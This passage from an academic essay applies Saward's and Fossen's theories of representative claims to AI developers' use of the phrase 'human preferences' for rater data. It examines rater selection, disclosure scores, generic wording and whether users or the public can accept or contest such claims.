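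Saward's theory would lead one to expect that the claim has helped to create the group it describes. Fossen illustrates how this can happen with an unimpressive king who sees a portrait of himself looking majestic. He gains confidence, stands up straighter and becomes more majestic. The portrait could change him only because he saw it and acted on it.

Something similar did happen to the raters in OpenAI's work on summaries. They presumably came to agree with the researchers partly because the researchers had trained them, so the developer had helped to form a group with a shared standard. But that group consisted of hired workers. Most people never saw the instructions or the comparisons and had no chance to adjust to them. People who use these models every day might gradually come to like the kind of answer they are used to, in a slower version of what happened to the king, but this is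 speculation.

Calling a group "humans" instead of "our labelers" also makes claims about it harder to resist. Fossen notes that people can resist a claim about a group by saying either "I'm not one of you" or "that's not who we are". Almost anyone can say the first about a company's labelers, but nobody can sensibly say it about humans. A person who dislikes what the model does therefore has to argue that the developer has described humans wrongly, which is much harder to show.

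### Does the theory need a referent?

In *Making representations*, a commentary in Schaap and Thompson's *Critical Exchange on Michael Saward's the representative claim* (2012), Simon Thompson disputed that Saward needs a referent as well as an object. He found that Saward's 2010 book describes the referent in three ways: as all the other things that the object might be, as the thing itself behind any picture of it, and as a group that materially exists. Thompson considered the first useful because it reminds readers that rival descriptions are possible. He thought the other two added only "an unnecessary metaphysical flourish". He argued that people have no access to the represented except through some description, so it does not help to posit something beyond all descriptions. He also noted that the referent seldom appears in Saward's own examples.

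This is a reasonable complaint about some of Saward's wording. Saward replied in 2012 that the referent expresses "the sheer materiality of people and things". That reply is unlikely to satisfy a critic who doubts that the theory needs the idea.

Fossen has a better defense, which is that two descriptions can conflict only if they describe the same thing. The referent is whatever they both describe, and it does not have to exist materially. Literary critics can disagree about Sancho Panza, the squire Cervantes invented for *Don Quixote*, because they all mean the same character. Thompson himself writes of rival interpretations of "the same object", and it is difficult to explain "same" without a referent or something equivalent.

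A reader needs to know which people two AI developers are describing to tell whether the developers disagree. Suppose one company reports that people prefer short answers and another reports that people prefer long ones. Both reports can be true if the first company means its contractors in Manila and the second means its paying customers, but at least one is wrong if both companies mean humanity.

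Whether the referent exists also matters in practice, even if Fossen is right that the theory doesn't require it to. A researcher can survey a product's users, or a sample of the world's population, and find that a developer misjudged them. No one can survey an idealized reasonable person, so a developer's appeal to such a person is very difficult to check and may describe little more than the developer's own opinion of what is reasonable.

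### One sentence, several audiences

The maker of a representative claim can address several audiences with the same words. In Saward's variations on his example of an MP, the audience might be her constituents, her party, the government or even herself, and she might stand for the interests of a majority, a minority or the nation. He notes that several of these versions can occur at once, and that an audience may receive a different claim from the one the maker intended. Saward's *Shape-Shifting Representation* (2014) concerns politicians who present themselves differently in different settings, which he considers common and not always undesirable. A developer can have a similar effect with a single sentence, because readers with different knowledge may interpret it differently.

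A member of the public who reads that a chatbot learned from human preferences may take "human" to include her. She has probably never heard of raters, and nothing in the sentence suggests a contractor following a page of instructions. For her, the subject of the claim is the chatbot, the only part of the process she has encountered, and the object is people in general.

A buyer is more likely to be interested in the people it is responsible for. A hospital would want to know whether the model suits its patients, and a government whether it suits its citizens. Buyers may give a lot of weight to a claim of value alignment. Smart and colleagues attribute the European Parliament's choice of Anthropic's models for its archives to the company's use of that claim, and add that governments have accepted it as sufficient grounds to regard the models as legally compliant. Like "human preferences",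 "value-aligned" doesn't specify which people it refers to, and an official could easily assume that they include the people she serves.

The developer's own staff may also be an audience. Saward allows for claims that people make mainly to themselves, such as a teacher's private belief that he represents his students' interests. He cites the political scientist Rodney Barker, who argued that rulers often justify their rule chiefly to one another, with the public as a secondary audience at most. Researchers may find it reassuring to believe that they are giving people what people prefer, even if no one outside the company hears the claim.

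Other researchers are best able to read the sentence narrowly. They know that "human preferences" usually means a dataset of comparisons made by hired people, and they can check the methods section to see who those people were. For the same reason, they may not notice a claim about anyone else. Saward suggests that makers tend to spell out a claim when it is new or controversial and leave it implicit when its form is familiar. Researchers have used "human preferences" as a technical term since at least 2017, and a researcher who uses it today may be thinking only of the comparisons.

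## Is "human preferences" a representative claim or only a description of data?

An AI researcher could object that "human preferences" is a label for a kind of data and makes no claim about whom the data represent. "Human" means that people made the choices, rather than an AI model or a scoring rule that a programmer wrote. "Preferences" describes the format of the data, in which each record contains a chosen answer and a rejected one. When Anthropic's raters picked the more harmful of two answers, the researchers still called the result a human-preference dataset, so "preference" can hardly have meant what those raters wanted. Psychologists similarly write "human subjects" to distinguish their participants from animals, without implying that those participants represent humanity.

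The objection that "human preferences" only describes data is serious. If every mention of people counts as a claim to represent them, Saward's theory can't distinguish speaking for people, as a politician does, from collecting data about them, as a census does. The objection also fits what some developers wrote. The InstructGPT paper denies aligning the model to any broader notion of human values, so it would be unfair to treat its use of a stock phrase as a representative claim.

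For a sentence in a methods section, the objection is probably right. But researchers also use the phrase to name what a system should follow. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people commonly understand alignment as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with "human preferences, values, or intentions". So a developer can say that alignment means acting in accordance with human preferences, and then that it trained its model on human preferences. A reader who combines these statements will conclude that the model is aligned, although the phrase meant people's wishes in the first and some contractors' choices in the second. The label on a bag of blood doesn't lead to this mistake, because nobody uses "human blood" to name a goal.

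Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier. People who disagree can all support such a term because it has no fixed meaning, and whoever defines it gains some power. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to "preferences" and "values". The objector can fairly reply that "human preferences" has a fixed meaning when it refers to a particular dataset. But when the phrase names a goal, its meaning is not fixed, and the developer has to supply one when deciding whom to hire and what to tell them.

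### Can a familiar phrase make a claim implicitly?

Saward would not expect developers to announce that they are making a representative claim, since he thinks people leave familiar claims unstated. In his examples, anti-globalization protesters in Genoa explicitly presented themselves to Western governments as representatives of the oppressed, while a member of parliament who asks a minister about a hospital in her constituency makes her claim implicitly, because she doesn't have to explain whom she is speaking for.

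The comparison with an MP doesn't help much here, because her claim is implicit in an office that everyone recognizes as representative, whereas "human preferences" follows a machine learning convention for naming data. The familiarity of that convention can explain why a developer left a representative claim unstated, but it isn't evidence that the developer made one.

Saward's 2006 article describes a representative claim as a double claim, about the people and about the would-be representative's capacity to represent them. "The model was trained on human preferences" makes at most the first part of that claim. A developer would make the second by adding that the model is therefore fit to settle some question on those people's behalf. Saward also writes that representative claims "only work, or even exist" if audiences acknowledge them in some way. An implicit claim therefore depends partly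 on how readers understand the words, which researchers can measure.

Saward would also deny that a description of people is ever just information. He criticizes Pitkin for treating portrayals of the represented like a landscape painting from which a viewer can learn how many trees were in the field. He argues that someone always chooses what to depict, and this is true of preference data as well. But a person can choose what to describe without claiming to speak for it, as a botanist does when counting only the oaks in a forest.

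### Portraying people without acting for them

Fossen's distinction between acting for people and portraying them gives the objector a stronger reply. He imagines the spokesperson of a retirees' association saying that she is there to speak for the elderly, that they deserve to enjoy their pensions, and that the government should not raise the retirement age. An opponent who asks what right she has to speak for the elderly disputes what Fossen calls a status attribution, which gives someone the role of representative. An opponent who instead says that the elderly have already benefited more than their share disputes a substantive portrayal, an account of what a group is like or wants.

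Fossen concludes that a person can say what a group's interests are without claiming to be its representative. By this standard, a company that reports that people prefer short answers portrays them, as a pollster does, but doesn't claim to be their representative. Fossen considers Saward's definition of a representative claim ambiguous because it covers both activities.

The phrase might not even amount to a portrayal. Fossen borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on pictures, in which a painting shows a fragile old man and its label identifies him as Churchill. Saying that the painting represents Churchill identifies its subject, while saying that it represents a fragile old man describes what kind of picture it is. "Human-preference data" could likewise describe what kind of data a company has without referring to humanity at all.

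If the phrase "human preferences" portrays people, the portrayal can be false, and a person who thinks a company has described her wrongly can ask for better evidence. If she instead objects to the company acting for her, she can ask what gives it the right to do so, and more accurate data would not answer that question.

Describing people's preferences is harder to separate from claiming to represent them when a developer acts on its description. On Fossen's account, representatives owe the people they represent a justification in terms of those people's interests. A company that defends its model's behavior by saying that people prefer it offers a similar justification. A baker who stops making rye bread because his customers prefer white does too, but nobody would call him their representative. Customers who want rye can go elsewhere, and he hasn't claimed to decide on their behalf.

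### What readers take from "humans prefer"

The comparison with "human subjects" helps the objector less given how psychologists report their results. In an article from UC Santa Cruz (2019), the developmental psychologist Maureen Callanan contrasts a report of how the five-year-olds in one study behaved with a statement about how five-year-olds behave. Linguists call the second a generic, a statement about a whole category without a limiting word such as "some" or "most". A psychologist who writes that she tested human subjects is naming her participants' species, but if she concludes that humans behave in a certain way, she is saying something about everyone.

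Callanan and three colleagues examined nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries. DeJesus, one of the team, reports in *How scientists communicate* (2020) that generics were more frequent in shorter formats and were not associated with the number of participants. AI developers followed a habit common in other sciences when they kept their broadest wording mostly for titles, abstracts and closing remarks.

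Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, found the habit in studies of how people respond to AI systems' explanations of their decisions. Of the 206 studies they reviewed, 107 gave the participants' country or region. In 75 of those 107 (70%), the researchers drew conclusions about "people", "users", "humans" or another broad category without restricting them to the population studied. Of those 75 studies, 63 had only Western participants. Studies with broad conclusions did not have significantly more diverse participants than the others. Under Peters and Carman's strict rule, one unrestricted sentence was enough to classify a study's conclusions as broad, however many careful sentences it also contained. The InstructGPT paper might well be classified the same way despite its disclaimer.

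Experiments on how readers interpret such sentences have had mixed results. In three experiments with 1,578 online participants and students, DeJesus and her colleagues found that people judged findings more important when a summary used generic language. Clelland and Haigh (2025) report in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that the generic language in those experiments affected how far readers generalized the findings in only some circumstances. In their own study, they showed 101 adults 18 health headlines, such as one saying that plasma therapy "helps" critically ill Covid-19 patients. Other versions said that it "helped" them or helps "some" of them. Participants rated the generic headlines as slightly more important and more widely applicable than those with "some", but no different from those in the past tense.

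Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, did find an effect of tense. They asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two chatbots (ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1) how widely 18 findings from psychology and biomedicine applied. The five-point scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Across people and chatbots combined, findings in the past tense were rated 0.36 points lower than generics, and findings hedged with "might" or "the study suggests" were rated 0.30 points lower.

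Specialists also read generics more narrowly than the public did. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower than laypeople, and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower. Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that knowledge of the field matters more than scientific training, but that conclusion is shaky because there were too few of these scientists to rule out a difference. Both chatbots read generics more broadly than laypeople did. Earlier studies found that chatbots often replace qualified claims with generics when they summarize research, so a developer's careful wording may not reach people who rely on those summaries.

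These differences are modest, and they apply most directly to full sentences like "humans prefer our models' summaries", which OpenAI's researchers used in a caption. None of the three teams tested "trained on human preferences", where "human" only modifies a noun. The teams also asked readers how widely a finding applied, not whether the study's participants had spoken for anyone. A person can believe that a drug trial's result holds for everybody without thinking of the patients as her representatives. The experiments therefore give some support to the view that broad wording portrays a broad group, but no evidence that readers take such wording as a claim to represent that group.

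### What job is the rater doing?

Whether raters could represent anyone also depends on what the developer hired them to do. Coyne distinguishes three ways to understand the job by asking why a developer should give any weight to a rater's choice.

On the extension reading, the rater tries to choose as the developer would, so the developer can overrule a choice it thinks is wrong. On the evidence reading, the rater knows or reveals something independent of the developer's opinion, so ignoring him would be irrational. His choice may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a model gave the correct dose of a medicine, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive.

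On the authority reading, the choice gives the developer a reason to act because of who made it, even if the developer thinks it was mistaken. Coyne doubts that a rater working alone could have such authority. He thinks a group might, if it represented the population and the company had agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by its judgments.

The table splits the evidence reading in two, because a rater can give evidence about a community by observing it or by being part of a sample of it. Most of the instructions are adapted from Coyne's examples.

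| Reading | An instruction that would suit it | Whom the rater stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | The developer |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this answer true, given what you know? | Nobody |
| Evidence about a community, from an observer | Would most people find this offensive? | Nobody, since the rater reports on other people |
| Evidence about a community, from a sample | Do you find this offensive? | The community, as a poll's respondents stand for a population |
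| Authority | As a representative of the community, how would you weigh helpfulness against harmfulness? | The community, as legislators stand for citizens |

Only the last two rows involve representing a wider public. Raters who extend the developer's judgment act for the company. Calling their choices "human preferences" identifies the raters but leaves out the company, a little like calling a lawyer's arguments "lawyer preferences" and leaving out the client.

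Coyne considers how companies selected and managed raters as well as how they described them. He classifies InstructGPT as extension partly because OpenAI screened applicants by how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cutoff. He classifies the work of Bai and colleagues as evidence partly because Anthropic did not filter its crowdworkers by agreement, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Coyne takes this as a sign that Anthropic wanted people who were good at thinking about complex questions. If so, it was looking for a kind of expertise, which doesn't require raters to represent anybody.

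Neither project fits its category perfectly. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could identify speech sensitive for different groups, which suggests that it wanted their independent knowledge. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which mixed some of the researchers' own judgment into the evidence. Coyne finds the authority reading in other work, such as jury learning, a 2022 method in which the person using a classifier decides which groups' judgments should determine its output, and in what proportions.

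Kirk and colleagues use an earlier distinction, between prescriptive and descriptive instructions, that separates some of the same cases. A developer who gives prescriptive instructions wants all raters to apply a single standard and treats disagreement as error. One who gives descriptive instructions lets raters decide what a word like "helpful" means, and may be interested in how they differ. Researchers sometimes do both. Kirk's team cites a page where Ziegler and colleagues call the evaluation of summaries subjective and then consider averaging away differences between raters as noise. A developer who has given prescriptive instructions can't easily present the results as what people want. Descriptive instructions leave that possibility open, although they give the raters no authority.

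### A test for the wording

A developer can use the phrase "human preferences" to label data, portray people or claim to represent them. A simple way to tell which is to replace the phrase with a plain description of where the data came from, such as "the choices of about 40 contractors who followed our instructions".

If the sentence still serves its purpose after the replacement, the phrase was only describing data. "We fitted the reward model to human preferences" passes this test easily. The new version is longer but more informative, and a researcher who wants to repeat the work loses nothing.

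If the sentence becomes much less persuasive, the developer was relying on people other than the contractors. It may have wanted readers to expect that people would like the model. That is a portrayal, and anyone can check it by asking more people. Or it may have wanted readers to regard the model's values as legitimate, so that even someone who disliked an answer should accept that it had been properly decided. This is a representative claim, because the preferences give people a reason to accept the result only if the contractors, their choices or the finished model can stand for those people.

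Two of Coyne's examples show the difference. A company might give its model an informal tone because people prefer one. Here the company is predicting people's taste, and Coyne thinks outsiders have no standing to demand a say. A company must also decide whether its model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks that refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy and that developers should obtain democratic input. If the company defends its policy to critics by saying that the model follows human preferences, it is asking them to treat the policy as partly their own decision.

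This test is narrower than Saward's definition, under which a company may be making a representative claim just by saying it knows what people want. The narrower test has the advantage of excluding pollsters and bakers, who also say what people want. It still includes implicit claims, since a developer can offer "human preferences" as a reason to accept a model's values without using the word "represent".

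By this test, OpenAI's statement that InstructGPT was aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" is a description of data. The replacement changes very little, because OpenAI had already specified whose preferences they were. The researchers also used the statement to limit what readers should conclude about the model, rather than to give the public a reason to accept the model's values.

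Kirk and colleagues quote a much broader statement from earlier research, which refers to a "text-based assistant that is aligned with human values". An assistant aligned with the values of about 40 contractors would sound much less appealing, so the phrase relies on the larger group for some of its appeal. But the phrase describes a research goal and gives nobody a reason to accept a particular model. At most, it portrays humans as having values that an assistant could follow.

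The same words can become a claim when a company uses them to sell a product, as Anthropic reportedly did with the European Parliament. An official could have read "value-aligned" as a prediction that the model was unlikely to embarrass the Parliament, or as a claim to represent Europeans, which would mean they had no grounds to object to the model's values. The official could not have known from the wording alone which the company meant.

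## Who could accept or reject the claim?

When a developer offers "human preferences" as a reason to accept a model's values, Saward would leave it to the people the developer claims to represent to accept or reject that claim. Political theorists can study how those people respond, but can't decide for them. So it matters who these people are, what they know about the claim, and whether they have any way to refuse it.

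### Saward's test of legitimacy

Saward proposed a test of democratic legitimacy in his 2010 book and restated it in *Fragments of equality in representative politics* (2016). A representative claim is legitimate to the extent that the "appropriate constituency" keeps accepting it while able to choose openly and without coercion. Drawing on the philosopher A. John Simmons's work on consent, Saward adds that people must accept the claim intentionally and voluntarily, without threats of violence or undue burdens. He sets no separate standard for a good representative because he takes democracy to mean that the people concerned decide.

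Nuske (2020) explains in *Who gets to judge?*, an article on interest groups, that the appropriate constituency has two parts. The intended constituency is the people the claim's maker aims to speak for, and the actual constituency is the people who see their own interests in the claim. If Maria writes to her landlord about the boiler on behalf of her building, her neighbors are the intended constituency. If another of the landlord's tenants, who lives across the street, reads a copy of the letter and thinks of her own cold radiators, she belongs only to the actual constituency.

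The size of the intended constituency depends on what "human" means. A company could quickly ask all of its raters whether they accept the claim, but nobody could ask all of humanity. A developer that leaves the word vague can benefit from the broad meaning when it describes its model and fall back on the narrow one when someone asks who agreed.

Saward also looks at conditions across society as a whole. He would ask whether:

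- people have many places and occasions to make representative claims and to respond to them;
- people have equal access, free of coercion, to the resources and standing they need to make claims of their own;
- different sorts of people can make different sorts of claims, on different grounds;
- those who make claims are responsive, and people feel encouraged to contest what they say;
- any group is so marginalized that it has no part in either formal or informal politics.

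All of these are matters of degree. Saward thinks that low acceptance in open conditions is revealing, but that observers can conclude much less from high acceptance in closed ones, because silence there has too many possible causes. Suppose 2% of people publicly object to a claim. If four in five of those who would reject it have heard it and can object, about 2.5% of people would reject it (0.02 / 0.8). If only one in fifty of them has heard it and can object, everyone would reject it (0.02 / 0.02 = 1).

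Many developers work in what Saward calls an open society, where people are free to criticize public figures and their claims. Anyone in California may write that an AI company doesn't speak for her. But to do so, she needs to know that the company has made a claim about her, and on what basis. Saward warns that a country that looks open from a distance can be full of exclusions up close.

### What companies disclose about raters

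The best recent evidence on what outsiders can learn is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its training data, and three of those bear on raters. The three cover the main sources of new data made by people, the instructions those people received, and the workers' locations, compensation and protections.

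On average, the companies earned 31% of the 12 points for data acquisition. IBM earned all 12, so it satisfied all three indicators on data made by people. Google and Meta each earned four points (33%), and Anthropic earned three (25%). OpenAI earned one (8%), so it must have missed at least two of those three indicators. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The published breakdown by topic doesn't show which points the companies with partial scores received.

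A company may get a full score without describing any raters. For the 2024 index, several companies disclosed more about data labor by saying that they didn't use any. The scores also depend partly on who prepared the report. Anthropic didn't prepare its own in 2025, so the index team compiled one from public sources, while companies that prepare their own can add information that outsiders couldn't have found. The scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

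Still, disclosure seems to be falling. The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stricter indicators and newly added companies explain some of the drop, but seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. Stanford CRFM, the research center that hosts the index, reports on its page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Meta had earlier disclosed its instructions for creating data but didn't for Llama 4, for which it published no technical report. Anthropic wrote that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary.

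### Raters and other researchers

Raters read the instructions, saw the answers and made the judgments, so they know more about that process than anyone else outside the company. But they may not know how the developer will describe their choices, and the raters for InstructGPT weren't told whose standards to apply.

A developer can't tell from a rater's choice of A over B whether she accepts a claim about what her choice stands for. On the usual form, she picks the better answer and has no way to say that she isn't speaking for anyone. She can object in other ways, for instance in the online chats that OpenAI and Anthropic held with some of their raters. But the researchers kept the final say over the instructions, and OpenAI screened applicants for agreement with its staff, which made it harder for a persistent dissenter to be selected. A rater who refuses the work loses the pay, which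 could well be an undue burden in Simmons's sense for someone who depends on it.

If raters freely accepted the claim, that would show that they were willing to represent others, but not that the others were willing to be represented by them. Similarly, Maria's willingness to write to the landlord doesn't show that her neighbors want her to.

Researchers outside the company learn about raters mainly from technical reports, so they learn less when companies stop publishing them. They are unusually well placed to object because they can read the methods and publish criticism in journals and at conferences. Their objections sometimes have an effect. After Wan and colleagues sent the companies their draft disclosure scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 disclosures each, and their scores rose by about 10 points. This changed what the public can find out, but the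 companies could earn every point without changing whose judgments they used.

### Buyers and regulators

Corporate buyers may have more influence, because they can ask questions before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) earned around five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, labor and computing behind their models. The researchers suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so wants assurances about how it was made, while ordinary consumers can do less with such information.

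This explanation is plausible, but the comparison only weakly supports it. Amazon scored only 17% for data acquisition, the same as the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also serve consumers. All four business-focused companies prepared their own reports, compared with three of the other nine, so the reporting method may explain part of the gap.

A large customer who objects can cost a developer money, so the developer has a reason to listen. But the customer cares whether the model works for its own purposes. A bank that checks how a developer paid and instructed its raters is assessing a supplier, and the bank's approval doesn't commit its account holders to anything.

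A government buyer looks like a stronger case, since it may itself represent the public. The closest example is the European Parliament, which, as Smart and colleagues report, chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company described Constitutional AI as value-aligned. But that claim concerned a written constitution, not the crowdworkers whose comparisons Anthropic also used, so the purchase doesn't show that any buyer accepted raters as standing for the public. It is also weak evidence that the Parliament accepted the constitution on behalf of Europeans, since choosing a tool for searching archives is a much smaller decision than choosing the values of a widely used model.

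Regulators can demand information that buyers and researchers can only request. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties due to begin in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this to improve disclosure, but they say the Act requires little other public disclosure. Its accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing the documents they must keep.

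A regulator can fine a company, so its objection can have serious consequences. But when a regulator finds a training summary complete, it has decided only that the company followed a rule about summaries. Its approval would count toward Saward's test only if the public could accept or reject the claim through the regulator. This could happen, for example, if a legislature debated whose judgments should guide AI models and gave the regulator the resulting standard to enforce.

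### Users, and people who never use the product

Most users are told very little about raters. They can still object to an answer by giving it a thumbs-down, complaining online or leaving for another product. A company may well respond, especially if many people do this. But it can't tell from a thumbs-down whether a user who disliked an answer also rejects the idea that hired raters speak for her.

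A developer might reply that people keep using the product. Wan and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and few of those people have ever complained about the phrase "human preferences". Saward's theory gives this reply some support. According to Nuske, Saward's 2010 book bases acceptance on "nonobjection", so a claim counts as accepted if a reasonable number of constituents don't object to it over a credible period in a broadly open society.

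The reply conflicts with Saward's other requirement, that people accept a claim intentionally. A person can't intentionally accept a claim she has never heard. Buying a product also doesn't usually mean agreeing with what its maker says about itself. Someone may buy a newspaper whose editors claim to speak for the nation because she likes the crossword. People use a chatbot because it is fast or free, or because their employer has built it into the software they need for work. Refusing to use it at work could be a considerable burden.

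Switching to a rival product doesn't help much either if the rival also doesn't describe the people whose choices trained its model. Use would be better evidence of acceptance if users had a relevant choice. For example, a company could offer two versions of a model, explain whose judgments had shaped each one, and let people switch freely between them. If most people tried both and stayed with one, the company would learn something about whose judgments they were willing to accept, but nothing about people who used neither version.

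People who are affected by a model but don't use it themselves are in the worst position to respond. Suppose an employer uses a model to summarize a job applicant's letter. The applicant may not know that a model was involved, let alone that raters once decided what makes a good summary. She has no account to cancel and no feedback button to press. She could complain to the employer if she found out, or press her government for new rules, but either would take much more effort than it takes a user to leave a product. The developer would probably not hear about it.

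### What an opinion survey would have to ask

Surveys could reach people who have no other way to respond, including those who never use AI. But asking whether people trust AI companies would not measure their response to this claim. Someone may distrust a company because of its electricity use, prices or effect on jobs, and still think that its raters have ordinary good sense. Someone else may trust the company completely without knowing that it has raters.

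Guasti and Geissel (2019), in *Saward's Concept of the Representative Claim Revisited*, complain that researchers often fail to distinguish making a claim from how it is received. They studied German cases that included a referendum on school reform in Hamburg and a process in Münster where residents proposed how to spend the city's money. People there rarely said outright that they represented anyone, and were more likely to say that the city needed more bike lanes, or that "seniors like me need park benches".

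Guasti and Geissel argue that such differences matter greatly for whether people can accept a claim. "Seniors like me" links the speaker to a group, and other seniors can agree or disagree that she is like them. A call for bike lanes alone gives people no such link to accept. "Human preferences" contains a link, but a very weak one, since it identifies the raters only as fellow humans.

A useful survey would therefore have to supply what the phrase leaves out, for example by telling respondents roughly how many raters there were, where they lived and what instructions they followed. It could then ask two separate questions: "Do you expect to like the answers this model gives?" and "Would you accept these raters' judgments as a reason for how the model handles a political dispute?" Only the second tests a claim to represent people, since the first tests a portrayal of their tastes. "Do AI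 companies reflect your values?" falls somewhere between the two, and a "no" could mean that the respondent dislikes the models, the companies or both. Asking who should decide a model's values comes closer to testing the claim to represent people, but a person who answers "the public" hasn't said whether she thinks the raters are a fair stand-in for it.

Saward requires acceptance that lasts, but even a well-worded survey would record each person's response on a single day. Respondents would often not have considered the matter before, and some would form an opinion as they read the question. Researchers would learn more by surveying the same people again after those people had heard arguments on both sides.

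### Reading back

According to Saward, the maker of a representative claim suggests to its audience that they belong to the group in question, that they should accept the maker's picture of the group, and that they should accept the maker as speaking for them. When people contest any of this, Saward says they are "reading back" the claim. They might ask, "who are you to tell me what I want?", or try to expose unstated assumptions that the claim relies on.

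Published criticism by AI researchers often does the last of these. When Smart and colleagues object that researchers reduce complex, culturally specific values to choices between two outputs, they dispute the picture of humans that such work presents. Kirk and colleagues do something similar when they argue that "alignment" has no fixed meaning. Saward allows observers as well as the intended audience to contest a claim, so both papers can count as examples of reading back.

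Criticism from specialists doesn't amount to rejection by the constituency. If the constituency is humanity, each critic is only one member of it. A critic who writes that a model fails to reflect the values of, say, rural Kenyans is making a representative claim of her own, and rural Kenyans may not have heard of her either. In their cases, Guasti and Geissel often found people accusing elected representatives of failing to represent a group, and thereby implying that they understood the group better. Such a critic may be right, but agreement among a few hundred specialists, even over many years, would be a poor measure of what everyone else thinks.

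Criticism matters to Saward's test mainly because it improves the conditions under which people accept or reject the claim. People who have read that "human preferences" came from a few dozen contractors know what the company is asking them to accept and can compare its description with another.

Reading back is harder when the claim itself makes people less audible. Saward warns that a claim can take over the voice of the people it describes, or make their presence seem unnecessary. He adds that elites with privileged access to the technologies and institutions of claim-making can use claims as weapons. A developer with a reward model has something like this access. An official who wants to know what people think of an answer can check the model's score faster than they can ask anyone, and may eventually stop asking. Yet Saward also thinks a claim can strengthen the people it describes by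 giving them an identity from which to dissent. For example, a company that says its model follows what humans prefer at least invites people to reply, as humans, that they prefer something else.

### Claims that developers make to themselves

Some claims never reach anyone who could accept or reject them, because their makers address them mainly to themselves or to one another, as Barker thought rulers do. Saward thinks these private claims can matter politically even though observers have little access to them, and that public claims are easier to contest.

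Developers might make the claim among themselves, in a meeting about whether to release a model. Someone points out that raters preferred its answers to the previous model's, and the others take this to mean that the new model is what people want. If they had doubts about how it handles religion or politics, the result may reassure them. The claim would then have influenced a product that millions of people will use, although nobody outside the meeting heard it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because companies don't publish the minutes and messages that would show it.

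In such a case the claim's maker and audience are the same people, or close colleagues, and they have an interest in agreeing. Their acceptance can't make the claim democratically legitimate unless they are also the constituency. The constituency hasn't rejected the claim either. An employee who says in the meeting that the raters were 40 contractors makes a useful point, but she can only reopen the question within the company. The company would have to make the claim in public before Saward's test could apply to it.

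Where open assessment is impossible, Saward accepts a second-best judgment, in which an observer may favor people who are working to make it possible and who base their claims on that work. His examples are Ken Saro-Wiwa, the Nigerian writer who campaigned for marginalized groups and lost his life for it, and Aung San Suu Kyi in her years of opposition to Myanmar's military rulers. Saward thinks that political restrictions in their countries made it difficult to assess how much support their claims had. A developer can't easily use this argument, since it could make open assessment possible itself by publishing its instructions and describing its raters. Researchers who press companies to do that have a stronger case for being given the benefit of the doubt.

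### Whose acceptance should count?

Theorists disagree about whether Saward has chosen the right judges. Wilker notes in *Who is the Relevant Audience?* that the people who accept or reject a claim could be the group it describes, the whole constituency or, in some political systems, the decision-makers themselves. She argues that a claim's legitimacy depends heavily on which of these groups judges it. A developer would probably want its customers to be the judges.

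Nuske, following the political scientist Eline Severs, objects that Saward's test shows whether people feel represented, not whether they are. She prefers Laura Montanaro's 2012 distinction between an organization's authorizing and affected constituencies. The authorizing constituency is the members, donors and followers who can give or withhold money and support. The affected constituency is the people whose interests are at stake in a collective decision. For Montanaro, a claim is democratically legitimate only if it gives the affected people a political presence and lets them authorize the representative and hold it to account. Nuske's example is a bakers' association that admits only professional bakers, so the people it speaks for are also the people who can discipline it.

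The two groups often differ. Nuske describes a 2006 study by Dara Strolovitch, who surveyed 286 advocacy groups in the United States, including groups for women, racial minorities and people on low incomes. The women's groups gave more attention to issues affecting better-off women, such as affirmative action in higher education, than to welfare reform, which mattered to poorer women, or social security, which affected women in general. Leaders also tended to describe the better-off women's issues as everyone's. A developer could make the same mistake by treating its paying customers' preferences as those of humans in general, although the study doesn't show that any developer has.

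Other critics want standards that don't depend on anyone's acceptance. Severs and Suzanne Dovi have called for a return to the ethics of representation, and Christopher Lord and Johannes Pollak worry that Saward's approach can't separate legitimate claims from preposterous ones. Saward replied in a later paper, which shares the main title *Making representations* with Thompson's commentary on his work. He argues that these critics too easily assume a viewpoint outside the practices that produce representation. He still sees a large role for theorists, who can examine the power relations and other conditions under which citizens judge a claim.

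Saward's reply is persuasive about people who know of a claim and have made up their minds, since a theorist would need a very good reason to overrule them, but less so about people who have never heard of it. Montanaro's account handles the second group better, though she wrote about collective decisions, and a company could argue that its own product's behavior isn't one. An observer using Saward's test can conclude very little from the silence of the job applicant whose letter a model summarized, while under Montanaro's test the developer can't call its claim to represent the applicant legitimate until the applicant has some way to answer it.

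## Do raters become representatives because the developer treats them as such?

A model summarized a job applicant's letter, and nobody asked her whether raters could speak for her. On Montanaro's account, that counts against the developer. On Rehfeld's account, the applicant could still have a representative, because a person becomes a representative when the relevant audience recognizes them as one, and that audience need not include anyone being represented. If the relevant audience for a rater is the company that hired her, the company may be able to make her a representative by treating her as one.

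### Negotiating an allowance

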